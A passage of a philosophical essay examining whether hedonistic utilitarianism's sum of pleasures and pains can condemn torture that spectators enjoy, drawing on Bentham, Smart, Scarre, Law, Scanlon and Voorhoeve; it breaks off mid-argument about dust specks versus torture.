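# Sadistic pleasure and bystanders' distress in the utilitarian sum: can adding up feelings condemn torture for enjoyment?

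## The torture cases and the sum that is meant to judge them

Utilitarianism is a family of ethical theories that judge acts by their effects on the well-being of everyone affected. In its oldest form, hedonistic utilitarianism, well-being is pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, an act is right if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain, summed over everyone affected. One awkward consequence is that if some people enjoy watching a person suffer, their enjoyment counts in favour of the act that causes the suffering, just as any other pleasure would.

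In *Justice*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel illustrates the difficulty with the Colosseum, where Roman crowds watched lions maul Christians. The victims suffer excruciating pain, but many spectators enjoy watching. Sandel asks whether a utilitarian has any grounds to condemn the games if enough Romans get enough pleasure from them. He allows that the games might coarsen people's habits or frighten those who could be next. But if these are the only reasons to stop the games, he asks, "isn't something of moral importance missing?"

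A common defence of utilitarianism also counts the distress of bystanders. Most people who learn of such a spectacle feel disgust or horror. These feelings are unpleasant, so they count against the torture along with the victim's pain, and the defender expects the combined suffering to outweigh the pleasure the torture gives.

Sandel discusses two other cases with similar arithmetic. In one, an interrogator tortures a terrorist suspect to find a nuclear device hidden in Manhattan. The other is Ursula K. Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a basement. In both, one person suffers for the benefit of many. The torture is meant to save lives in Manhattan, and the child's misery secures good harvests and tender friendships in Omelas. These benefits don't require anyone to enjoy the suffering, whereas the Roman spectators' only gain is their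 enjoyment of it. Here, "malicious pleasure" means pleasure in another's suffering, and a "sadist" is anyone who feels it.

### What goes into the sum

Ethical hedonism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, is the claim that only pleasure has positive value and only pain or displeasure has negative value. Fletcher (2008), in *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism*, splits it into three parts: nothing except pleasure and pain is good or bad for its own sake, every pleasure is good, and every pain is bad. A hedonist who accepts all three cannot set the spectators' pleasure aside for being nasty. He also cannot ignore an onlooker's disgust if "pain" covers unpleasant feelings in general, as the common defence requires.

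Hedonism alone does not determine what anyone ought to do. Fletcher points out that someone could think pleasure is the only good and still agree with Robert Nozick that other people's rights limit what one may do to them. That person could accept that the Colosseum crowd's pleasure is good and still call the games wrong. Utilitarianism rules out this position by adding a duty to produce as much net pleasure as possible.

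Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, explained how to do the adding in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. His method is to take one of the people whom the act affects most directly and list each pleasure and pain it gives that person, both at first and later. The value of each depends on how intense it is, how long it lasts, how certain it is and how soon it comes. The next step is to add up the pleasures, add up the pains and take the difference as that person's balance. The last is to do the same for everyone else affected, then compare the total of the good balances with the total of the bad ones. Bentham took a community to be a fictitious body made up of its members, so he thought its interest was just the sum of theirs. He did not expect anyone to work through all of this before every moral judgement, only to keep it in view.

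The hedonic sum is the total pleasure an act causes minus the total pain. Two rules set the weights in this sum.

One rule of the sum is that equal amounts of happiness count equally, "whether felt by the same or by different persons". John Stuart Mill stated it in a note to the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, replying to Herbert Spencer, who had argued that the principle of utility rests on a prior principle that everybody has an equal right to happiness. Mill answered that this rule is the principle of utility itself, and that the only deeper assumption is that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to other measurable quantities. This kind of equality gives the man in the arena little protection, because a unit of his pain counts exactly as much as a unit of a spectator's pleasure, and the pleasures of many spectators are added together.

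The other rule is that a pleasure's source does not affect its value. Bentham wrote that even the pleasure a cruel man takes in his enemy's pain, "taken by itself, is good", and that until bad consequences arrive it is as good as any other pleasure that is no more intense. Mill's support for this rule is less certain, because he thought some kinds of pleasure more valuable than others even in equal amounts. Philosophers have long disputed whether Bentham was right about malicious pleasure, but the plain hedonic sum counts it as he did.

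### The formula and a worked example

For a torture that some people enjoy and others abhor, the sum is short enough to write on one line:

W = nS − V − mD

Here n is the number of sadists, S is what each sadist gains, and V is what the victim loses. There are m bystanders, and each loses D through bystander distress, which is the disgust, horror or moral distress that people other than the victim feel when they see or learn of the act. W is the total for the torture compared with doing nothing, which scores zero.

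Because W is a comparison, each letter stands for a difference. If a spectator would otherwise have spent a pleasant afternoon at the baths, only the extra enjoyment he gets from the arena counts. If the victim dies, V includes the pleasures he would have had as well as his agony. Someone who is half thrilled and half sickened is counted once, using the net of the two feelings. The formula also treats all sadists as alike and all bystanders as alike. This is false of any real crowd, but harmless because S and D can stand for averages.

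Now put in some numbers. They are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything of the kind. Let each sadist gain 2 units, the victim lose 1,000 and each bystander lose 1, and suppose there are 600 sadists and 300 bystanders. Then

W = 1,200 − 1,000 − 300 = −100

and the torture is worse than doing nothing. Without the bystanders the total would have been +200. In this example the common defence does exactly what its supporters hope: the victim's pain is not enough to outweigh the crowd's pleasure, and the distress of the people repulsed by it makes up the difference.

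A positive W would make the torture better than doing nothing, but for a utilitarian it is right only if no other option scores higher. Suppose the organisers could instead stage a chariot race, which hurts nobody and gives each of the same spectators 1 unit. With 1,000 sadists the torture scores +700 and the race 1,000, so the organisers ought to stage the race. But each new spectator adds 2 to the torture's score and only 1 to the race's, so the torture scores higher once the crowd passes 1,300. Philosophers also usually stipulate that there are no such alternatives. In Richard Yetter Chappell's *Conscientious Sadism* (2021), for instance, the population can either torture an unwilling innocent person or do nothing.

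The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism describes classical utilitarianism as a combination of many distinct claims, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* lists six main features. Because of consequentialism, the formula has no term for the victim's rights or the sadists' motives. Hedonism determines what S, V and D measure. Impartiality gives everyone's units the same weight, and inclusivity brings in everybody the act affects, however remote. Aggregation, which means adding the gains and losses of different people into one total, supplies the plus and minus signs, and maximising turns the total into a verdict. Scarre, in *Utilitarianism and Evil*, traces the trouble to aggregation and maximising, together with the assumption of a common scale. A doctrine that adds up different people's happiness and tells us to maximise the total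 will sometimes require us to sacrifice one person's interests, even his life, for the sake of the others. Someone who dislikes the result in the Colosseum could give up any one of the six features, but it matters which one they choose.

### Two objections that are easy to run together

If more sadists join the 600 in the earlier case, each adds 2 to the hedonic sum. The sum is zero with 650 sadists and +2 with 651. In general, it turns positive when the number of sadists exceeds (V + mD)/S, the threshold number. This threshold is finite whenever S is greater than zero, however large the victim's pain and the bystanders' distress may be. The verdict objection is that the hedonic sum justifies the torture if there are enough sadists, and that a theory with this implication must be mistaken.

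The counting objection, by contrast, holds that malicious pleasure should not count in favour of torture at all, even when it is outweighed. It does not depend on a packed stadium, so it applies even to the original example. The total there is −100, which condemns the torture, but without the sadists' pleasure the total would have been −1,300. On the hedonist's accounting, the pleasure of 600 people has cancelled more than nine-tenths of what was wrong with the act.

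Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, finds the usual torture cases too contrived for anyone to worry that utilitarianism will often give the wrong answer. He thinks philosophers imagine large crowds to make vivid that for a utilitarian "a single sadist's pleasure counts as a good thing". On that view, the more the sadist enjoys the act, the closer it comes to being permissible. Hugh Upton's *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2000) contains a similar complaint, that for a utilitarian sadistic pleasures must add to human happiness and so morally offset the victim's suffering.

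One of Law's own examples has no wrong verdict in it anywhere. A superhero catches criminals and never causes more suffering than the job requires, but he enjoys the suffering he does cause. Compare him with a colleague who does all the same things to the same people and takes no pleasure in it. The superhero acts rightly in both versions. Yet the hedonic sum is higher in the world with the sadist, and Law expects most people to find that hard to accept. (He also argues that the sadist really does benefit from his pleasure, so he does not think the utilitarian can escape by denying it.)

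Chappell asks us to imagine that the torture is already under way and we cannot stop it, but we can switch off the pleasure centres in the sadists' brains while it lasts. In the worked example, this would lower the total from −100 to −1,300, so a hedonistic utilitarian has to regard it as a serious loss, somewhat worse than torturing a second person. Chappell is inclined to think that switching off the pleasure of malicious sadists would be good. He is less sure about sadists who bear their victim no ill will, which suggests that the malice troubles him more than the pleasure does. But anyone who shares his view of the malicious sadists has accepted the counting objection, without supposing that the torture was ever justified.

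The common defence offers some answer to the verdict objection, since adding 300 horrified bystanders moves the total from +200 to −100. It does not answer the counting objection, because the sadists' 1,200 units of pleasure still count in favour of the torture. They would still count if a defender raised the number of bystanders to a million.

### The charge that the result is arbitrary

Someone who is happy with the answer of −100 might still suspect that it came out that way by luck. That suspicion can mean several things.

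Adding up feelings can make the verdict depend on how many people enjoy the torture or are distressed by it. By this sum, the torture is wrong if 600 sadists attend but better than doing nothing if 651 do, although the lions and the agony are the same. It also becomes better than doing nothing if 101 of the 300 bystanders never hear about it, since W is then +1. Most people do not think the wrongness of torturing a man depends on how many people attend or find out.

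Another version is about circularity. A bystander who is asked why she is horrified will probably say that it is wrong to torture someone for fun. At least part of her distress may be belief-dependent, meaning that she feels it only because she believes the act is wrong. But the sum is supposed to determine whether the act is wrong. If the bystanders all came to believe that the games were fine, and their distress vanished as a result, W would go back up to +200 and holding the games would, by this standard, be better than not holding them. The case against the games therefore seems to come from the bystanders' moral judgement rather than from adding up feelings.

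The verdict also depends on the relative sizes of S, V and D. Multiplying all three by ten would not change it, because only the sign of W matters for the comparison with doing nothing. But the example assumes that being tortured is 500 times as bad as watching is good. If each sadist gains 3 units instead of 2, W is +500, and if each gains 1.5, it is −400, so the choice of figure determines whether the sum condemns the torture. Sandel raises a more general form of this worry when he doubts that all values can be converted into a single currency without loss.

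The last version is aimed at people who try to repair the sum. An obvious repair is to leave out malicious pleasure, which gives −1,300 and answers both objections. But the utilitarian needs a reason to leave out that term and keep the others. If the reason is that the sadists' pleasure is a feeling about what happens to somebody else, then the bystanders' distress should be left out too, and only the victim's −1,000 remains. If the reason is just that the pleasure is wicked, the utilitarian seems to be using a moral standard that did not come from adding up pleasures and pains. The exclusion looks ad hoc unless he can give a reason that he would still accept in cases where he did not already know which answer he wanted.

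## Why hedonism counts the sadist's pleasure as a good

In the formula W = nS − V − mD, the sadists' term is positive because hedonists take every pleasure to be good, whatever it is a pleasure in. Chapter V of Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* lists fourteen kinds of simple pleasure, and the ninth is the pleasures of malevolence. These are pleasures "resulting from the view of any pain supposed to be suffered" by a person or animal one bears ill will. The pain only has to be supposed, so a man who enjoys the thought of his enemy's agony gets the pleasure even if the enemy isn't suffering. Bentham's category is a little narrower than malicious pleasure, which needs no ill will. It would exclude a Roman who enjoyed watching lions kill a man he had nothing against, though his pleasure would presumably belong under another heading.

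Bentham also noticed that the pleasures and pains of benevolence and malevolence, unlike all the others on his list, presuppose a pleasure or pain in somebody else. He called them "extra-regarding". An onlooker who suffers at the sight of the victim's suffering has a pain of benevolence, so the sadist's enjoyment and at least some bystander distress are both extra-regarding, and Bentham did not give either less weight for that reason.

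In Chapter X of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham argues that no motive is bad in itself, because every sort of pleasure is good in itself and a motive is just the prospect of some pleasure or of escape from some pain. If cruelty is a bad motive, that is because of what it leads people to do. He thought ordinary language hides this. Some motives have hardly any names except disapproving ones, such as "lust" and "avarice", so anyone who says a good action came from avarice seems to contradict himself. "Cruelty" is surely another of these disapproving names.

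Bentham gives little argument for the premise. He says that if it were false, the words "good" and "evil" would have no meaning. But the claim is also weaker than it sounds, because he applies it to a pleasure "taken by itself". *A Table of the Springs of Action* explains that this means supposing the pleasure neither prevents a greater pleasure nor produces a greater pain. He could therefore think that the harms of malicious pleasure almost always outweigh it, and still call it good. He and his critics disagree about whether the pleasure is good at all once those harms are set aside.

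### A sadist alone in the universe

In his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), the philosopher J. J. C. Smart describes a universe with only one sentient being, who falsely believes that there are others in exquisite torment and is delighted by the thought. Smart compares this universe with one that has no sentient beings and one whose only inhabitant has the same false beliefs but grieves over them. He judges the deluded sadist's universe the best of the three, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm.

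With one sadist, no victim and no bystanders, W equals S, the first term of the sum. If the sadist's delight and the other being's grief each have a size of 2 units, the sadist's universe scores +2, the empty one 0 and the compassionate being's −2. So the hedonist also has to rank the compassionate being's universe below an empty one, which some readers may find harder to accept than ranking the sadist's first.

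Smart admits that it is hard not to feel repugnance at the deluded sadist, but he thinks the feeling is misleading. If someone had given us an electric shock every time we tasted cheese as children, we would now find cheese disgusting, but our disgust would not be evidence that cheese is bad. In our universe sadists invariably do harm, so we have learned to recoil from sadism. Smart thinks we would be better disposed towards it in a universe where some odd law of psychology made sadists' schemes backfire and do a great deal of good. The word "bad" adds to the confusion because it can express a dislike of something in itself or of its effects. We can easily tell these dislikes apart when a state of mind sometimes has good effects and sometimes bad ones, but we are likely to confuse them when its effects are nearly always bad.

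This seems a plausible account of how the repugnance could arise even if the pleasure were perfectly good, but it is not evidence that the pleasure is good. Pleasure usually comes from things that do us some good, such as food, rest and company, so by the same reasoning, long association could presumably also make a worthless pleasure look good.

In his 1996 textbook *Utilitarianism*, Scarre calls Smart's explanation a travesty of the truth. He thinks people condemn the sadistic mentality partly because of the damage sadists do, but also because wanting others to suffer is deplorable in itself, and no less so when the sadist is mistaken about whether anyone is suffering. Law observes that Smart offers the example to support utilitarianism, but that it often doesn't have that effect. Smart held that ultimate moral principles express attitudes and can be argued for only up to a point, and he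 wrote that he was not "very moved to argue the point". He also expected the disagreement to make no difference in practice, since there are always enough other reasons to abhor real sadists.

Fletcher isolates the sadist's pleasure by comparing two cases of the same torture. People who object to malicious pleasure often compare torturing someone for fun with, say, playing football for fun, but those acts and their victims differ, so the wrongness of torture can affect how we judge the pleasure. In Fletcher's first case, X tortures Y and feels nothing, while Y suffers 100 units of pain. In the second, X does exactly the same thing and gets 50 units of pleasure from it. The totals are −100 and −50, and the only question is whether X's pleasure makes the second outcome any better.

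Other factors may still affect our judgment of this example. A victim who can see that his torturer is enjoying himself will probably suffer more, so Fletcher stipulates that nobody can detect the pleasure. We may also be reacting to X's character. Fletcher borrows Smart's point that a disposition to enjoy torture is nearly always dangerous, and that it is easy to slide from calling it dangerous to calling it bad in itself, and then to calling the pleasure bad in itself. The pain in these examples is also usually pointless. To remove that influence, Fletcher imagines two dentists who each pull a tooth to prevent future toothache. Both are as gentle as they can be and their patients suffer equally, but one dentist secretly enjoys the patient's pain. Fletcher finds it less obviously wrong to say that this dentist's pleasure has some value.

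I suspect many readers will agree about the dentist.

But Law's example of the sadistic superhero has the same structure, and Law expects people to balk at it. Part of the difference may be that the patient benefits from the extraction, whereas the criminals do not benefit from being caught, though neither author relies on this. Fletcher claims only that some malicious pleasures have value, and he allows that hedonism may be wrong to grant value to all of them. A hedonist has to hold that they all have value, including the pleasure of watching a man die when his death serves no other purpose.

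Goldstein (1989) argues in *Pleasure and pain* that all pleasure is good in itself and all pain bad in itself, and that philosophers who make exceptions are wrong. On this view, a pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Malicious pleasure is as pleasant as any other, so it has whatever makes other pleasures good. Goldstein thinks the principle holds always and everywhere, and uses it against relativists, who think that what is good depends on one's society.

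Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, starts instead from experience. Someone in severe pain has evidence, just from having it, that the pain is bad in some way, and Rachels thinks similar considerations support the view that all pleasures are good in some way. He then argues that this value gives everyone a reason to act, so I have as much basic reason to promote your pleasure as my own. The hedonic sum depends on this further step, because a critic can agree that the spectator enjoys the arena and that this is good for him, but still deny that anyone has a reason to provide that enjoyment.

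### Does the sadist really gain?

A utilitarian who finds Smart's conclusion hard to live with might argue that sadists do not gain from their pleasures after all. This would be a very effective reply, because if S were zero or less, no number of sadists could justify the torture. Scarre attempts it with an argument about self-respect, which Law sets out as follows:

1. Self-respect is an essential component of well-being.
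2. Respect for others is necessary for self-respect.
3. Gaining sadistic satisfaction involves failing to respect others.
4. So a gain in sadistic satisfaction cannot be a gain in well-being.

Scarre takes the first premise from John Rawls, who ranked self-respect as perhaps the most important good that any rational person wants. Health and money are not much use to somebody who thinks his life is worthless. For the second, Scarre quotes James Baldwin: "Whoever debases others is debasing himself." The spectator in the Colosseum shares his humanity with the man in the arena. If being human is not enough to save that man from the lions, it cannot be a reason for the spectator to think well of himself, and the spectator would have to concede that there was nothing very wrong with throwing him to the lions too.

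The argument applies even to Smart's deluded sadist, whose victims do not exist. Scarre thinks the sadist's delight in cruelty still shows that he does not value humanity, and so leaves him no basis for valuing himself. The being who grieves over imaginary victims keeps his self-respect. Correcting his beliefs would be enough to make him happy, whereas the sadist would need a different character to be happy.

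Scarre acknowledges that the Alabama sheriff Baldwin had in mind, who abuses Black people, may think very highly of himself. The sheriff's self-esteem rests on being white, so the abuse may even raise it. But Scarre argues that the sheriff is deceived about what happiness is. He has never grasped what other people's lives are like from the inside, so he misses the friendship, sympathy and deeper self-respect that would come with seeing them as his equals. The loss is "no less grievous", in Scarre's view, even though the sheriff does not notice it. Scarre admits that a utilitarian who went back in time to explain this to Genghis Khan would probably be killed.

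Hugh Upton replies in *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* that sadistic pleasure either damages a person's self-respect to some extent or destroys it completely. He finds partial damage plausible, but it does not solve the problem. Complete destruction would, but he thinks Scarre could only stipulate this, and that a utilitarian has no reason to do so.

In the worked example, each sadist gains 2 units. If the damage to his self-respect reduces that gain by 1, S falls to 1 and the threshold number rises from 650 to 1,300. Each spectator's pleasure still counts in the torture's favour, so a large enough crowd can still outweigh the harm. If the damage reduces the gain by 2 or more, S is no longer positive and there is no threshold number. Scarre therefore needs every sadist to lose at least as much as he gains, however much he enjoys himself.

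Scarre replied that he was not stipulating anything. He argued that a sadist who enjoys the suffering of beings with the same essential qualities as himself implicitly insults those qualities in himself, and so cannot respect himself as a human being. Scarre added that happiness differs from pleasure, so a pleasure that demeans the person who has it need not make him happier. He would extend the argument to cruelty to animals, since they share our capacity to suffer.

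This may be a reasonable view of happiness, but a hedonist cannot use it. The sum adds up pleasures and pains, and Scarre's reply concedes that the sadist has the pleasure. A loss of self-respect can enter the sum only as a painful feeling or as pleasures missed. The sheriff may well miss some pleasures, but whether they outweigh his enjoyment is a question of fact that the idea of self-respect cannot settle. Scarre would not be much troubled by this, because his defence is meant for utilitarians who are not hedonists. *Utilitarianism and Self-Respect* (Scarre 1992), the first version of the argument, begins by observing that modern utilitarians have largely given up the view that well-being consists solely in pleasurable sensations.

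Law thinks it fails even there, because Scarre conflates distinct things. One mistake concerns self-respect. A racist might respect himself more deeply if he recognised that everyone matters, but that does not mean he has no self-respect now, or too little to live well. He may be honest in business, good to his family and kind to animals, and justifiably proud of all of it.

Law also argues that Scarre confuses which character it is best to have with which satisfactions do a person good. Law grants that kind people have better lives than cruel ones, but thinks a man who is already cruel may still benefit from getting what he enjoys. Law makes the same point against Robert Adams and Fred Feldman, who tie the value of enjoyment to the worth of its object. Law replies that a life full of evil pleasures might be bad, but each pleasure might still make it slightly less bad.

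Law imagines three people near a public torture. A good person sees it and is sickened. A sadist sees it and enjoys it. Another sadist, who would have enjoyed it just as much, walks past without noticing. Law concedes that the good person is the best off of the three, but he thinks the sadist who didn't notice is worse off than the one who did, because he has all the same defects of character and didn't get the pleasure.

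One might object that watching the torture made the spectator crueller, and so took him further from a happy life. Law replies by supposing that both sadists are already so hardened that one more torture makes no difference. One might also object that the spectator will be sick with guilt afterwards. Law doubts that this is true of every sadist, and adds that even if it were, the guilt would be separate from the pleasure, so the spectator would still have had something good followed by something worse.

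Law tests whether an enjoyment benefits someone by comparing two lives that are alike except that only one contains it. For harmless trifles, such as the satisfaction of throwing a ball of paper into a bin from across the room, nearly everyone will agree that the life with the enjoyment is a little better. How far the comparison should convince anyone about the two sadists depends on what they already think of them. Someone who thinks that relishing torture is bad for a person will say that the sadist who watched is worse off. Law replies that the pleasure feels much the same from the inside as the pleasure of a good book, so his opponent must explain why it does a person no good. Answering "because it is immoral" would beg the question.

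Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, accepts the burden. He agrees with Law that hedonistic utilitarianism has an objectionable feature, but denies that evil pleasure is good for us. He begins with two cases where enjoyment seems to matter in opposite ways. It may be right to kill a badly injured animal to end its suffering, but we think that nobody should enjoy doing it, which would be hard to explain if pleasure were always good. It is also good to give to charity and better to give cheerfully, which would be hard to explain if pleasure were never good.

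Playford's solution is that pleasure's proper role is to accompany things that are good in themselves. On this view, a person's capacity for pleasure works as it should when he enjoys giving but malfunctions when he enjoys torture, and the malfunction is bad in addition to the torture itself. Playford finds some support in experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres up to seven thousand times an hour, and ignored food even when they were hungry. He thinks a human life like that would obviously be bad, and that a hedonist has trouble explaining why.

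Playford gives Law the distinction he asked for, but it is not clear that it settles the case of the two sadists. Both men have the same faulty capacity for pleasure. The only difference is that one has had occasion to use it, and Playford still has to show that using it makes that man worse off. A faulty capacity may be a bad one of its kind without being bad for the person who has it. Like Scarre, Playford cannot help a hedonist, since he has to recognise goods other than pleasure before he can say which pleasures are working properly.

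### Why the counting objection survives

None of these attempts removes the sadist's pleasure from a sum of pleasures and pains. According to hedonism, every pleasure is good, and according to utilitarianism, whatever good an act produces counts in its favour. Together, the two doctrines imply that the sadist's pleasure counts in favour of torture. According to the counting objection, it does not, so at least one of the doctrines is false.

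This argument holds even if the sum never justifies torture. In the formula, raising S by one unit raises W by n units, whatever the values of V, m and D. That is why Law thinks the objection would survive even if every sadist ended up hating himself, since the guilt would count against the pleasure but would not remove it from the sum.

Law's grimmest example is a rape by several men. He does not suggest that a utilitarian would ever approve of it, but the utilitarian sum counts each additional man's pleasure as a good, while most of us think each additional man makes the crime worse. A utilitarian can fairly reply that each attacker also adds to the victim's suffering, probably by far more than the pleasure he gets. This reply does not apply to a man who only watches, unseen, and whose presence the victim never discovers. On the hedonist's account, his pleasure makes the outcome slightly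 better.

Playford objects to part of Law's reasoning, correctly pointing out that a utilitarian does not have to think torture is wrong only because sadists feel guilty later, since the victim's pain also counts. Playford adds that this pain will always outweigh the sadists' pleasure, but it does so only while the crowd is below the threshold number, and Law's objection does not depend on either claim.

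A hedonist can accept the result without contradiction. He can say that the outcome is slightly better if the torturer enjoys himself, that the torture is still wrong, and that people who enjoy such things are dangerous and should be discouraged from it. He can add, as Smart does, that we resist the result because we have seen cruelty do harm all our lives. The sadist's pleasure may then seem to count in the sum without affecting what anybody should do.

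But counting the sadist's pleasure as a good can affect what people should do even when the torture is plainly wrong. Suppose the games in the worked example are going ahead and a guard cannot stop them. He can spare the victim 1 of his 1,000 units of pain, but only by turning away one of the 600 sadists, who would gain 2 units of pleasure from watching. The choice affects nobody else. The total is −100 if the guard lets the sadist in and −101 if he turns him away. The hedonistic utilitarian must therefore tell the guard to let the sadist in, leaving the victim with the extra unit of pain so that one more person can enjoy watching.

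The size of the crowd doesn't matter here, because the guard is weighing one man's pleasure against another's pain. Letting a larger pleasure outweigh a smaller discomfort isn't strange either. If the guard could spare the victim a very slight pain only by depriving a passer-by of a much greater, innocent pleasure, some people would find the choice at least difficult. The hedonist might worry that admitting the sadist will feed his appetite for cruelty, but we can suppose, as Law does, that he is already as cruel as he will ever be. That leaves the claim that the sadist's pleasure in the victim's agony gives the guard a reason to prolong that agony. A hedonistic utilitarian can consistently accept this claim, but cannot present it as merely adding up pleasures and pains.

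## Whether many small enjoyments can outweigh one person's agony

Without bystanders, the hedonic sum is W = nS − V, where n sadists each gain S and the victim loses V. In the worked example, each sadist gains 2 units and the victim loses 1,000, so 500 sadists bring the total to zero and the 501st makes it +2. In general, the threshold is V/S sadists, which rises if the agony is worse or the pleasure fainter. If each sadist gained only a thousandth of a unit, it would take a million of them to offset the victim's loss.

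The number of small enjoyments needed to outweigh one person's agony is finite only if enough small pleasures can exceed any finite pain. Ordinary numbers behave this way, since enough copies of any positive number add up to more than any other number. The hedonic sum represents pleasures and pains by ordinary numbers, so using it assumes, without argument, that they behave this way too.

Someone could avoid the threshold by letting each extra pleasure count for less. If the second spectator's pleasure counted half as much as the first's, the third's half as much as the second's, and so on, the crowd's total pleasure would never reach 4 units. But then the value of one spectator's enjoyment would depend on how many others were enjoying the same thing, which contradicts Mill's rule that equal amounts of happiness count equally.

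A more popular repair gives pain extra weight. Doubling V moves the threshold from 500 to 1,000, and multiplying it by a million moves it to 500 million. Prioritarians, who think benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, get a similar result. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, acknowledge that with any finite weight, some number of small pleasures, perhaps an astronomical one, would still outweigh the suffering. The extra weight changes some decisions. If the guard could spare the victim 1 unit of pain by turning away a sadist who would gain 2 units of pleasure, the two choices are equally good when pain counts double, and the guard must turn the sadist away when it counts for more. But the guard would still have to admit a sadist whose pleasure was great enough to outweigh the victim's extra pain, even after weighting.

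### A football match instead of a torture

The same arithmetic applies to people who wish nobody harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has fallen on his arm, his hand is mashed, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should not wait, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million.

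The viewers enjoy the football, not the shocks, and would enjoy it just as much if Jones were at home watching too. Yet if each viewer would lose 2 units from the interruption and Jones would lose 1,000 from waiting, the sum goes against Jones once there are 501 viewers, just as it goes against the man in the arena once there are 501 sadists. The verdict objection therefore applies even without malice, and leaving malicious pleasure out of the sum would protect the man in the arena but not Jones.

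The counting objection hardly arises here, because few people think the viewers' enjoyment is worthless. They think only that it should not outweigh Jones's agony. Someone could consistently accept that the enjoyment of enough football viewers justifies leaving Jones where he is, and still refuse to count any sadist's pleasure.

The Romans inflict the pain they enjoy, whereas waiting for the final whistle lets Jones's pain continue, and this difference might affect our reactions. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, suggests that readers recoil from Omelas mainly because its citizens wrongly use the child for their own benefit. His own reaction fades if the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness does not depend on her misery, even though rescuing her would still destroy that happiness. Nobody uses Jones either, but his case is a better test of whether *small*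 benefits can add up to outweigh agony, because each viewer would lose only a quarter of an hour of football, whereas Omelas would lose everything.

Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. In his 1998 book, he compared people's reasons one pair at a time. Jones's reason to want the shocks to stop is stronger than any one viewer's reason to want the match to go on, so the size of the audience is irrelevant. However, pairwise comparison also makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers from a rising tide instead of one. Scanlon offered a tie-breaking argument for saving the larger group, but Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, quotes his later remark that this part of the book "seemed to me least satisfactory".

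Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, now calls the ban on adding across people a mistake. He thinks reasons add up, but only when they are relevant to the decision, and that relevance depends on how the people are related as well as on how much is at stake. The broadcaster has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and may even have taken their money for it, so it ought to consider how many of them will be watching when it schedules routine maintenance. But Jones's agony cancels what it owes each viewer, which leaves nothing to add up. Scanlon says the same of strangers who have no such claim on us. He admits that deciding what is relevant is a moral judgement, so his theory explains less than he would like. A utilitarian could also distinguish relevant from irrelevant happiness, he says, but the aim of maximising happiness gives no obvious reason to do so.

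### Counting only claims of comparable size

Limited aggregation is the view that smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is close enough to it in size. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims. He intends it to fit two common beliefs: that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, and that we should save one person from death before sparing any number of people a very minor harm.

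In a later paper, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve spells out the procedure. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. Her claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One then chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

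Voorhoeve tests whether many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one by imagining someone who cares about himself as much as morality permits. This person may use his own medicine to prevent his paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so on this test enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death. But it would be wrong for him to let the stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

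In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 63.9 per cent of 532 respondents gave this pair of answers. Only 4.1 per cent gave the utilitarian pair, that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death and so can enough headaches. Most respondents were philosophy students at the London School of Economics or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and Voorhoeve does not claim that they represent anyone else. Still, the view appeals to more people than the few who have defended it in print.

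Voorhoeve applies the principle to public spending on naturally occurring harms, but it would also apply to the arena. Nobody may leave a stranger to be tortured for the sake of an afternoon's entertainment, so the spectators' claims are irrelevant, and no number of them could outweigh the victim's. The football fans' claims are irrelevant for the same reason.

But only their small size rules these claims out. Suppose two desperately unhappy sadists would each gain 800 units from watching. Each gain is comparable in size to the victim's loss of 1,000, and together they exceed it. Voorhoeve could reply that his test allows only morally proper desires, and a desire to be entertained by torture is not one. That seems right, but it excludes the sadists because of what they enjoy, and it would do so even without a limit on aggregation.

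Limited aggregation also has the odd consequence that the option of saving one person can change which other people a rescuer should save. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand cases of paraplegia, but a severed finger is too small a harm to count against a death. A rescuer who can prevent either the paraplegia or the severed fingers should save the fingers. If he then learns that he could instead save one person from dying, he should switch to preventing the paraplegia, even though this does nothing for the dying person.

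Voorhoeve answers with an example about a spare room. You may keep the room empty, although it would be admirable to give it to an asylum seeker. Then an old friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You may no longer keep the room empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. The friend's request rules out keeping the room empty even if someone else gets it, so this pattern need not be absurd. It is less clear that a dying man's need works like a promise.

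### From torture to a speck of dust

The best-known argument for unrestricted adding proceeds by small steps. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, uses it to argue that enough people with a speck of dust in the eye are worse than one person being tortured. It needs two premises:

1. Replacement: making a pain very slightly milder, while inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people, makes things worse.
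2. Transitivity: when one outcome is worse than a second, and the second is worse than a third, the first is also worse than the third.

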